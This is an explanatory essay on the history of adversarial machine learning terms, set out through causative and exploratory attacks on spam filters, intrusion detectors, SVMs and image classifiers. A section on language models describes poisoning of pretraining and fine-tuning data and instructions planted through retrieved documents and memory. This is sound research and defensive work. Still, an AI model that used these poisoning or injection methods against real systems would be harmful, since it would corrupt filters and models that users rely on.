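# Causative and Exploratory Attacks: The Training-Time and Test-Time Divide in Machine Learning Security

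## What are the parts of a learning system that an attacker can reach?

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Spam filters, many network intrusion detectors and the language models behind chatbots work this way. The examples and the inputs that the finished software handles often come from strangers, so an attacker may be able to supply either. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

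Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, divided attacks on learning systems into two basic kinds in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Causative attacks influence what a system learns through control over some of its training data. Exploratory attacks leave training alone and probe the finished system or exploit the errors it already makes. Researchers now more often speak of training-time and test-time attacks, or of poisoning and evasion. All these pairs of terms assume an identifiable point where learning stops and use begins. Whether that point can be identified depends on the system's parts and on who can write to each of them.

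### A spam filter

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a simple spam filter that Graham built for his own mail. Its training data were about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. Each message has a label, spam or legitimate, which is the correct answer for that example. A program splits every message into words and other fragments, called tokens, and counts how often each token occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. From these counts, it calculates the probability that an email containing a given token is spam. This method found signs of spam that nobody would have thought to write down as a rule. For example, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

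The counting procedure is the learner, the part of the system that turns training data into a model. The model here is a long table of tokens and their probabilities. When a new message arrives, the filter looks up its tokens, picks the fifteen whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5, combines those probabilities into one number, and treats the message as spam if that number is above 0.9. The table changes only when somebody runs the learner again.

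More elaborate systems have the same anatomy. In the notation of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, the training data is a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The learner searches a family of possible classifiers for the function f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

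The sum runs over the training data, and ℓ is a penalty for each wrong answer. The term ρ(f), weighted by λ, penalises complexity, which makes the learner less likely to memorise quirks of the examples.

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter classifies as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. ("Positive" here means only that the filter has flagged the message, as with a positive medical test.) Reducing one error tends to increase the other, and the two are rarely equally harmful. Graham estimated that for most users losing a legitimate email is ten times worse than receiving a spam, and he doubled the counts from legitimate mail to make the filter more lenient. A hand-written rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam but also flagged 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. The learned filter missed fewer than 5 spams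 in 1,000, with no false positives.

An attacker may want a spam filter to make either kind of error. False negatives let advertisements reach readers. False positives can send a rival's bid for a contract to the spam folder or, if there are enough of them, lead the victim to turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes both motives and presents attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that had more than 700,000 downloads by then.

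The learner and the finished table sit on the operator's machines, so an outsider would have to break in to change them. New messages can come from anyone with an email account. Spam changes, so a filter has to be retrained on recent mail to keep up. Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, for example every week, on all the email its staff receive. Anyone who can email the staff of such an organisation can therefore also add an example to the training data.

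Attackers can also reach the labels, at least where the operator asks the public for them. An attacker who writes a message does not necessarily decide how it is labeled, and Nelson and colleagues assumed that every attack email would be correctly labeled as spam. Graham wanted each user to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that clearing an inbox would produce the labels. Gmail does something similar on a vast scale. Its filters learn from users who mark a message as spam or signal that they want a sender's mail, as Kumaran (2022) explained on Google's behalf in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*. But spammers can also act as users. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", and Gmail saw at least four large attempts of this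 sort between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

### The assumption that an attacker breaks

A learner can measure its mistakes only on the examples it has, but the operator cares about mistakes on messages that have not arrived yet. The stationarity assumption connects the two. It states that the training data and the later inputs come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of message appear in both, in the same proportions. A filter that does well on a large enough sample of old mail should then do well on new mail, but this is not guaranteed if the assumption fails.

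The stationarity assumption fails to some degree even when no one is attacking the learner. Google reports in its security white paper for Workspace customers that 63 percent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. An attacker, however, can make the assumption fail in a chosen direction by controlling some of the training data or some of the later inputs. Barreno and colleagues in 2010 called the analysis of learning under a broken stationarity assumption "the crux of the secure learning problem".

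At test time, an attacker can reach the inputs to a trained model. Bursztein describes a real case in which a spammer noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer added an invisible attachment before it, filled with the names of reputable websites, so that the filter would take this innocent text into account. The attack left the filter's model unchanged and relied on a message unlike the spam the model had learned from.

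An attacker who can get messages into the training data of the spam filter SpamBayes can change how it scores ordinary words. If s is the share of spam messages that contain a word, and h the share of legitimate messages that do, the word's raw score is s / (s + h), where 0 indicates legitimate mail and 1 indicates spam. Suppose the training data holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 20 of the legitimate ones and no spam, so its score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 emails, each containing a whole dictionary, and the operator files them as spam. The word now occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, and its raw score rises to about 0.83 (SpamBayes then smooths the score a little to allow for words with few examples). The same happens to thousands of other ordinary words. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, 101 such messages, about 1 percent of the training data, were enough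 to leave most users with no reason to keep the filter.

The attacker sent email in both the Gmail and SpamBayes cases. In Gmail's case, a working model received a strange message. In the SpamBayes case, the attacker's email corrupted the model, which then misclassified normal messages. An email that arrives on Monday as an input to classify may be training data by the weekend, and its content doesn't determine which role it plays.

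### A language model

Spam filtering and language modelling have recently begun to overlap. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from 2024, describes a large language model that the company trained on phishing, malware and spam and now uses to help review the messages users report. Language models in general can also be described in terms of data, learner, model and input, although they have more parts, and many more people can write to those parts.

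A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Its weights, often billions of numbers, play the same role as the table of word probabilities. They are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the learner runs through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token at each position more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, gives the quantity to be maximised as the sum, over all positions t, of log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) is the probability that the model assigns to token xₜ given all the tokens before it.

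No one has to label this data, because the text already contains the right answers. This removes an obstacle for attackers, since someone who writes a web page supplies both the example and its answer, while someone who writes a spam email needs another person to give it the label the attack requires.

Pretraining datasets are far too large for any staff to read. *Closing the Loop* (2026) used about 9 percent of a collection of about 2.28 trillion tokens for a single training run. The collection was mostly filtered web text, with some mathematics, code and instruction-following data. In principle, anyone who publishes on the open web can add text to such a collection, provided it passes the filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a less obvious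 route. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy domains on a list and replace their content.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Typically they first train it on sample requests and answers. Then they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores as a reward while adjusting the first model's weights. These stages use much less data than pretraining, and fewer people have access to it. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) classes the likely attackers here as insiders, either a curator who tampers with the sample answers or a paid evaluator who ranks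 answers dishonestly.

Outsiders can sometimes influence fine-tuning too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own files, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) includes among its attackers someone who can only upload data through such a service and observe the model's outputs afterward. A supplier who offers a finished model for download can change its weights directly.

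After training, the weights stay fixed and only the context changes. The context is all the material a model receives before it produces an answer. It usually starts with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Both the developer and the user can write to the context.

The comparison with the spam filter becomes less accurate here. The filter gives each email a score, and scoring one email doesn't change how it treats the next. Text in a language model's context can contain facts, worked examples or commands, and any of these may affect what the model does with the rest of the context. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A sentence in a document that the user only wanted summarised can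 therefore work as an instruction.

Documents often enter a model's context without the user having chosen them. In retrieval, the software around the model searches an index or the web for relevant material and adds what it finds to the context. Anyone who can edit one of these sources can therefore write to the context. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories as examples. The attacker needs no account with the AI company and no contact with the victim, and filling in a form might be enough to plant a support ticket.

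Many systems also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the software adds to later contexts. Storing a note does not change the weights, but it may change the system's behaviour for as long as the note remains. Users write to memory by talking to the system. They may also be able to affect each other's memories, since Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list contamination of memory between users among the known weaknesses.

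Attackers can also reach the system through user feedback. People rate and correct a model's answers, and developers can use those ratings and corrections in the next round of training. Batzolis and colleagues draw this as a loop from the deployed application back to the data at the start of the process, and warn that hostile feedback can pass through it into later versions of the model. Gmail's "not spam" button creates the same kind of loop for a spam filter.

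Under the right conditions, outsiders can write to nearly every part of a language model system, often with the same piece of text. A web page published today may be in a retrieval index tomorrow and in a stranger's context an hour later. It may also end up in a memory store and, next year, in the pretraining data of a new model. If the page contains something malicious, people are likely to call all of this "poisoning", a word that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider insufficient by itself because what is poisoned differs each time. The Berkeley division more definitely distinguishes attacks that influence what a model learns from attacks that only influence what a finished model is given to read. Does it matter to the attacker or the defender at which of these points an attack takes place, and can the points still be told apart in systems built like this?

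## What did causative and exploratory mean when the terms were introduced?

Barreno and colleagues introduced the terms in a 2006 paper whose running example was network intrusion detection. In the example, a detector classifies each network event as normal or as an intrusion, and "attack" refers only to attempts to subvert the detector's learner. They defined causative attacks as those that influence the training data, and exploratory attacks as those that use other means, such as probing the learner, to "discover information".

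By 2010 the definition of exploratory attacks had changed. In their paper from that year, Barreno and colleagues wrote that these attacks "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". Barreno (2008) had already used this wording in the dissertation *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, which also described exploratory attacks as taking place after training.

The 2006 and 2010 definitions of "exploratory" cover slightly different attacks. A spammer who correctly guesses that a few polite words will get an advertisement past a filter exploits an error without first learning anything about the filter, which fits the 2010 definition better than the 2006 one. Someone who queries a filter to work out what its users write to each other about discovers information, as in the 2006 definition, but needs no misclassification. In 2010 the Berkeley group discussed leaks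 of this kind as a subject for future research, outside the main classification. Both versions distinguish causative from exploratory attacks by whether the attacker affects training. "Exploratory" covers every attack that does not, which may be why its definition could change while that of "causative" hardly did.

Barreno thought causative attacks were, in one sense, the more fundamental attacks on learning. Many kinds of software, including software that follows hand-written rules, perform badly on cleverly altered inputs, but only a system that learns from data can form a wrong model because someone fed it bad examples. Exploratory attacks still belonged in the analysis because an attacker may be able to exploit regularities in learned models.

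The taxonomy has two other axes. The first is whether an attack violates integrity, by getting harmful inputs accepted, or availability, usually by getting harmless inputs rejected. The second is whether the attack targets particular inputs or is indiscriminate.

### The two games

The 2010 paper also describes each type of attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. This is more precise than the verbal definitions, since it lists what each player controls and when. The exploratory game goes as follows:

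1. The defender chooses H, a procedure that turns training data into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses A_E, a procedure that determines which inputs the classifier will face in use. (The E stands for evaluation.)
3. Training data X arrives from a distribution P_T, which the attacker does not control. The defender's procedure turns it into a classifier, f = H(X).
4. The attacker's procedure takes whatever the attacker knows about X and f and produces a second distribution, P_E = A_E(X, f).
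5. The classifier labels a set of inputs E drawn from P_E, and the players add up the cost of its answers, Σ C(x, f(x), y), where y is the correct label of input x.

The attacker commits to A_E before the classifier exists, but A_E is a plan that can depend on the classifier that training produces. It may include sending test inputs and observing what happens to them, which Barreno and colleagues call a probing attack. An attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the learner may not need to probe.

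The causative game differs from the exploratory game only at step 2, where the attacker chooses both A_E and A_T, a procedure that shapes the training distribution P_T. In the exploratory game the attacker influences the inputs while the defender controls the classifier, but in the causative game the attacker has some influence over both.

The causative attacker can therefore do everything the exploratory attacker can, and can also alter the training data. A causative attacker who leaves that data unchanged is playing the exploratory game, so the two types are nested, although their names suggest opposites. A learner built to withstand causative attacks has to cope with both contaminated training data and hostile inputs after training. One campaign can also use both powers, as some of the group's own examples do.

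### Attacks through the training data

In one of these examples, a spammer plans to advertise watches with the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign starts, the spammer sends the victim "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" This sounds like harmless advice, but it contains the same nine distinct words as the sales pitch, so a filter that only records which words occur in an email cannot tell the two messages apart.

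Suppose that the training data holds 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and that "watch" appears in 200 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. SpamBayes gives the word a raw score of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8, a fairly strong sign of spam. If 150 copies of the harmless message enter the training data as legitimate mail, the word appears in 200 of 5,150 legitimate messages and its score drops to about 0.51. SpamBayes ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so "watch" no longer counts against the advertisement.

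The spammer uses A_T to send the harmless messages and A_E to send the pitch. The main difficulty is timing, because the filter has to retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign begins. The attack is also less effective if the product's name is already common in spam. If "Viagra" appeared in 1,000 of the 5,000 spam messages and in one legitimate one, the same 150 messages would only lower the word's score from 0.999 to about 0.87.

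In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song used both powers in a similar way against Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise malicious code that changes its appearance from copy to copy. One of Polygraph's learners looked for a set of features that all the malicious samples shared. In what Barreno and colleagues describe as a red herring attack, the attacker adds irrelevant features to every sample that the defender will train on, and the learner wrongly treats them as necessary parts of the malicious code. The attacker then leaves them out of later copies, which pass the filter.

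Some causative attacks need only the training data. Chung and Mok developed the allergy attack against Autograph, a system that writes its own rules for blocking worms. Autograph first looks for machines that behave as if they were infected, for example by scanning the network, and then derives blocking rules from the traffic those machines send. An attacker can scan the network on purpose to attract Autograph's suspicion and then send traffic that imitates legitimate requests to some service. Autograph learns to block such requests, and ordinary users lose access to the service. The attacker never has to persuade a person to apply the wrong label, since Autograph assigns labels according to behaviour that the attacker can fake. (*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* later used "poisoning" for causative attacks that inject specially crafted examples into the training data.)

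*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) gave a general answer to how much of the training data an attacker needs, well before the Berkeley terms existed. It used the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule that errs on less than a fraction ε of new examples, whatever distribution the examples come from. Valiant added malicious errors in 1985. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability β that an adversary supplies it. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. Theorists still study this model, for instance in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

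Kearns and Li proved that, for nearly any class of rules worth learning, no learner can be sure of succeeding if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 10 percent, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1 percent. An attacker who controls one training example in eleven can therefore rule out any guarantee of 90 percent accuracy.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. For example, suppose a filter receives newsletters and invoices, and one of the two is spam while the other is legitimate. Whichever is spam makes up 10 percent of all spam, whichever is legitimate makes up 10 percent of all legitimate mail, and everything else is easy to classify. If newsletters are spam, the attacker plants invoices among the spam examples and newsletters among the legitimate ones. If invoices are spam, the attacker does the reverse. When one example in eleven is forged, every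 eleven spam examples contain, on average, nine easy messages, one newsletter and one invoice in both situations. The legitimate examples are just as uninformative, so the training data gives no basis for choosing between the two, and a wrong choice means errors on 10 percent of the spam and 10 percent of the legitimate mail. Collecting more data does not help because the proportions stay the same.

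Malicious errors are much harder to tolerate than random ones. Kearns and Li contrast their result with earlier work by Angluin and Laird, in which learners for some classes of rules can cope with random mistakes in the labels at rates close to one half. Kearns and Li also showed that, given enough examples, a rule that comes close to minimising disagreements with the training data will be accurate enough as long as β is less than ε/4, though finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

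In this model the adversary corrupts only the training examples, and the learned rule is then tested on clean ones. In the terms of the Berkeley games, the adversary uses A_T but not A_E. The bound describes the best that any learner could do in the worst case, so a particular filter may fail with far less contamination, as SpamBayes did.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues tested the dictionary attack described earlier on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. They drew the messages from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the mail of the energy company Enron. Attack messages made up 1 percent of the training data. The group tried three word lists: the Aspell English dictionary, the 90,000 most common words in a set of Usenet newsgroup posts, and an "optimal" list of every possible token, which no real attacker could send. SpamBayes sorts mail into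 legitimate, spam and unsure, and the table shows how it classified the legitimate messages.

| Attack | Classified as legitimate | Unsure | Classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| All possible tokens | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list was shorter than the dictionary but did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails. The share of actual spam that the filter recognised also rose, from 80 percent to at least 98 percent, because the filter now treated nearly every email as suspicious.

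The attack is larger than the figure of 1 percent suggests, because the attack emails are enormous. In their original experiments, Nelson and colleagues calculated that when such emails made up 2 percent of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested that limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message might help. Mason added that a very similar attack had been described in 2004 and that there had been no sign of spammers using it in the four years since. The experiments show that the filter was vulnerable, but they do not show that anyone was exploiting it.

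The focused attack aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the email is likely to include, which sharply raises those words' spam scores. The scores of the email's other words fall a little, because the filter has now seen more spam without them, but not by enough to offset the rise. The attack works better when the attacker guesses more of the email's words. With 1 percent contamination, 78 percent of target emails still got through as legitimate when the attacker guessed a tenth of their tokens. That fell to 30 percent at three tenths, 5.8 percent at half, and zero at nine tenths or more.

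This difference in aim affected how well a defence the group tested worked. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, trains small filters with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse at classifying a set of known emails. RONI caught every dictionary attack message, and the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail returned to 95 percent. It caught only 7 percent of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the tokens, and 25 percent when the attacker had guessed them all. A focused attack harms one future email, which may have little in common with the emails RONI tests on. RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments.

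### Attacks on a finished filter

Spammers in the 2000s mostly used exploratory attacks. In a good-word attack, which Wittel and Wu studied in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005, the spammer adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail to an advertisement until they outweigh the suspicious ones. The reordered watch pitch has the same aim, but it lowers the score of "watch" for all future mail, whereas a good-word attack leaves that score at 0.8 and offsets it with innocent words in the same message.

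To do this well, the spammer has to know which words are good. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could learn just by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones arrived. They assumed that the spammer has an ideal sales pitch and that every word added or removed makes it less effective. The spammer's task is to find a version that passes the filter with as few changes as possible.

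Their method for spam filters applies to linear classifiers, which give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer starts with a legitimate email that the filter accepts and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal pitch. The spammer then undoes the differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes, and also tries replacing two differences with a single new one. The search stops when neither step improves the message further.

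Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting disguise never needs more than twice as many changes as the best possible one. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message through than the two weakest changes in the current version combined, and the search would already have replaced those two with it. The spammer never has to reconstruct the whole filter, or even work out which words can ever affect its decisions, which is computationally intractable in general.

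Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labeled by their recipients. One was a naive Bayes model, a type common in spam filtering, and the other was a maximum entropy model. Over half of the successful searches came within 17 percent of the smallest possible number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50 percent. When the spammer chose from the 1,000 most common English words, the median search took about 25,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, these figures rose to 261,000 and 119,000. In 16 percent of the runs against naive Bayes and 28 percent of those against maximum entropy, the search could not begin because it found no two messages that differed by a single word and were classified differently.

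These are large numbers of emails to send to one account, although Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could succeed with far fewer. The attack is exploratory in both senses. The spammer uses the test messages to discover information about the filter, as in the 2006 definition, and the finished advertisement to exploit a misclassification, as in the 2010 definition. The attack depends on the filter staying the same throughout, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns would still be useful against a filter that retrains often.

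In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues tried to build a spam filter that anticipates the spammer's disguise. In their model, each change to a message carries a known penalty for the spammer. The defender works out the spammer's best disguise against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, then builds a new filter that treats an innocent-looking message as the possible product of that disguise. Lowd and Meek objected to the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, which they considered rarely true in practice. Barreno and colleagues criticised the model for always keeping the defender one step ahead, since the spammer optimises against the old filter and cannot react to the new one. The new filter is also designed for disguised spam, so if a spammer changes nothing, it misclassifies some messages that the old filter would have classified correctly.

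All these exploratory attacks aim to get something harmful accepted. The Berkeley group found few that used a learner's existing errors to deny service, and suspected that an attacker who wanted to do so but couldn't influence training would find easier methods. A more basic reason is probably that a fixed classifier's decision on a legitimate email depends only on that email, so a spammer can't affect it by changing their own messages.

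Most of the exceptions the group could think of work around this obstacle. An attacker could send intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, so that a system that blocks the sources of intrusions cuts that machine off. Another could delay everyone's mail by sending many emails with images to a filter that analyses images slowly. A spammer could put the victim's address in the "From" field of a large spam campaign, which would fill the victim's inbox with bounced messages, vacation replies and angry complaints. In that last case, the victim cannot find the emails that matter even if the filter classifies every message correctly.

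## How did the distinction become poisoning versus evasion?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) kept the Berkeley terms, and three of its five authors had also worked on the 2006 paper. It presented the taxonomy as a way to classify attacks on online machine learning systems, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors that retrain periodically on new data. Because these systems keep training while in use, an attack counted as causative if it influenced the training data, even after deployment.

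Huang and colleagues returned to roughly the 2006 definition of exploratory attacks, which was about discovering information. But most of the exploratory attacks they discuss aim to get something malicious past a detector. For example, one intrusion detector looked for unfamiliar sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, but could only examine a few calls at a time. Tan and colleagues rewrote attacks on two standard programs so that every sequence short enough for the detector to examine also occurred in normal use. The attacker needs knowledge of the detector to do this, but isn't trying to learn anything from it.

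Huang and colleagues also added privacy to the properties an attack can violate, along with integrity and availability. They thought an exploratory attacker could probe a finished classifier for information about its training data, while a causative attacker could plant training examples that make the system reveal something about the other examples.

Huang and colleagues used the word "evasion" for an aim that an attacker could pursue through either a causative or an exploratory attack. In one case study, they described using a causative attack "to achieve evasion", a phrase that would sound contradictory a few years later. The target was a detector that learned normal traffic patterns on Abilene, an American research network, in order to notice denial-of-service attacks. An attacker could first send extra traffic along the route of the planned attack for a week, so that the detector would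 learn to treat large swings there as normal. When the extra traffic raised average volumes by 10 percent, the share of attacks that the detector missed rose from 3.67 to 28 percent, even though the attacker could only observe traffic at one entry point.

### Two attacks on support vector machines

The narrower meanings of "poisoning" and "evasion" are clearest in two papers from 2012 and 2013, both about attacks on support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The examples closest to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine its position, so a single well-placed example can move it.

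In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to construct such an example. They trained an SVM on 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. The attacker added an image of a 7 to the training data with the label 1, then changed its pixels in small steps. Each step went in the direction that most increased the SVM's errors on a separate set of 500 images, and the attacker updated the SVM after each one. In the runs that the paper illustrates, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. A mislabeled image without the pixel changes did much less damage.

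One image is about 1 percent of a training set this small. The error rate kept climbing as more attack images were added, though results varied considerably between runs. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the learner and all of its training data, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov considered generally unrealistic. It also assumes that the attacker chooses the label of the new image, which they noted a spammer can't count on doing.

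*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the second paper to a puzzling result. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files using an SVM with a nonlinear boundary, and their most aggressive attempt to evade it worked for only 0.025 percent of the malicious files. They suspected that the boundary was too complicated for an attacker to work backwards from. Biggio and Roli's group noticed that the attack suited linear classifiers and had hardly tested a nonlinear one. An SVM gives each file a score, and an attacker can use the gradient of that score to find the changes that would lower it fastest, without having to work backwards from the boundary.

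*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, using half the files for training. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removing objects from a PDF can break it. When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 0.5 percent of harmless files, a linear SVM almost always missed a malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Nonlinear SVMs were harder to evade. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust only because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, which gave the attacker no direction to follow. The attack became considerably more successful against nonlinear SVMs and neural networks when it also steered each file towards the typical features of harmless ones.

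The attacker could evade the detector without full knowledge of it. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker collect 100 similar files, ask the detector to classify them, and train a substitute detector on its labels. Files designed to evade the substitute evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files designed with full knowledge of it. The results were similar when the substitute learned from the files' true labels, so the attacker did not need to query the real detector.

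The Berkeley games let a causative attacker manipulate both the training data and the test data, but each paper studies only one of these powers. The attacker in the 2013 evasion paper may not manipulate the training data, and a footnote refers readers interested in other attacks to the Berkeley taxonomy. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) covers both attacks but assumes that the poisoner does not manipulate the test data. Studying each power separately makes its effect easier to measure, and it also turns the nested categories of the Berkeley games into two separate ones.

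### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to test-time attacks while studying how deep neural networks represent images. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. They got AlexNet, a well-known object recognition network, to classify a range of pictures as ostriches with changes that were hard to see. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

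Random changes are much less effective than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, a classifier still recognised 51 percent of them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Other models also misclassified many of the adversarial images, including some models trained on entirely different images, although the rate varied from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair of models.

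Szegedy and colleagues described these errors as blind spots of neural networks. Their account includes no attacker who would gain from having an image labelled an ostrich. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues had expected the search to visibly change the background or the object, and were surprised when it did not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) soon introduced a much faster way to make adversarial examples. Many researchers then took up the subject, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years. Most work on defences concerned attacks at test time, while attempts to poison deep networks were still preliminary.

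Biggio and Roli thought the newcomers had overlooked a decade of research. Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, had studied the same problem in spam filters from 2004 onwards, yet many papers treated 2014 as the start of the field. The oversight also had practical consequences. For instance, a defence called distillation failed against attackers who trained a substitute model, a method that Biggio and colleagues had already demonstrated in 2013.

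They also objected to the idea that an adversarial example has to be as close as possible to the original. The smallest change that causes an error is a good measure of how sensitive a network is. But an attacker will usually prefer a larger change that makes the model confidently wrong, because a slight adjustment to the model could undo an attack that stops just past the decision boundary. A spammer, for example, doesn't need an email to look identical to an earlier draft as long as it still sells watches.

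### From influence to timing

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the security and privacy of machine learning, organised attacks by stage of the pipeline. The two main stages are training and inference, which is the use of a trained model on new inputs. The survey cited the Berkeley group for the word "exploratory" and applied it to attacks at inference time.

This division classifies most attacks the same way as the Berkeley definition, but the two can disagree. Suppose an attacker steals a copy of the training data and uses it to build a substitute model to test attacks on before sending them to the real system. Papernot and colleagues count reading the training data as an attack on the training phase, "the simplest and arguably weakest" of its kind. By the Berkeley definition it can't be causative, since the victim's model learns exactly what it would have learned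 anyway. The attack belongs to training only because the attacker gained access to data at that stage of the pipeline.

The categories also differ for an attacker who tampers with the learning algorithm itself, a case the newer scheme handles better. Papernot and colleagues call this logic corruption and place it in the training phase. The Berkeley definition of a causative attack mentioned only influence over training data, so it excluded an intruder who rewrote the learner's code, even though this could affect the model much more than changing the data.

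Biggio and Roli kept an axis called "attack influence", with the values causative and exploratory. Their definition was close to the Berkeley one, with a causative attacker able to manipulate both training and test data. But they noted that these scenarios are "more commonly known as *poisoning* and *evasion* attacks", and they describe poisoning as an attack staged at training time and evasion as the manipulation of inputs at test time. By then, most researchers were using the names of two attack techniques to refer to what had been two levels of attacker power.

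Textbooks followed the same pattern. Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) has separate chapters on attacks at decision time and on data poisoning. Edwards's 2026 textbook of the same name contrasts evasion "at inference" with poisoning and backdoor attacks on the training phase.

### What happened to "exploratory"

"Poisoning" was an obvious replacement for "causative", but "exploratory" had covered too many things for one word to replace it. The survey by Papernot and colleagues uses "exploratory" in two ways. Its introduction contrasts exploratory attacks, which induce particular outputs, with "oracle attacks", in which an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to extract the model. Later, exploratory attacks include both those that force wrong outputs and those that collect evidence about the model. The version published in 2018 keeps both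 usages, though it now explicitly classes collecting evidence as an attack on confidentiality.

Biggio and Roli reserved "evasion" for attacks that cause errors and gave separate names to attacks that gather information. In model extraction, the attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to queries. In model inversion, the attacker uses the answers to recover private information, such as the face or fingerprint template that a biometric system stores for a user. Papernot and colleagues also discuss membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The table shows how the terms shifted up to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a survey of defences.

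| Source | Changing what a model learns | Making a trained model err | Extracting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | causative | exploratory | exploratory |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | causative | exploratory | exploratory or causative, as a privacy violation |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | poisoning, logic corruption | exploratory | oracle or exploratory |
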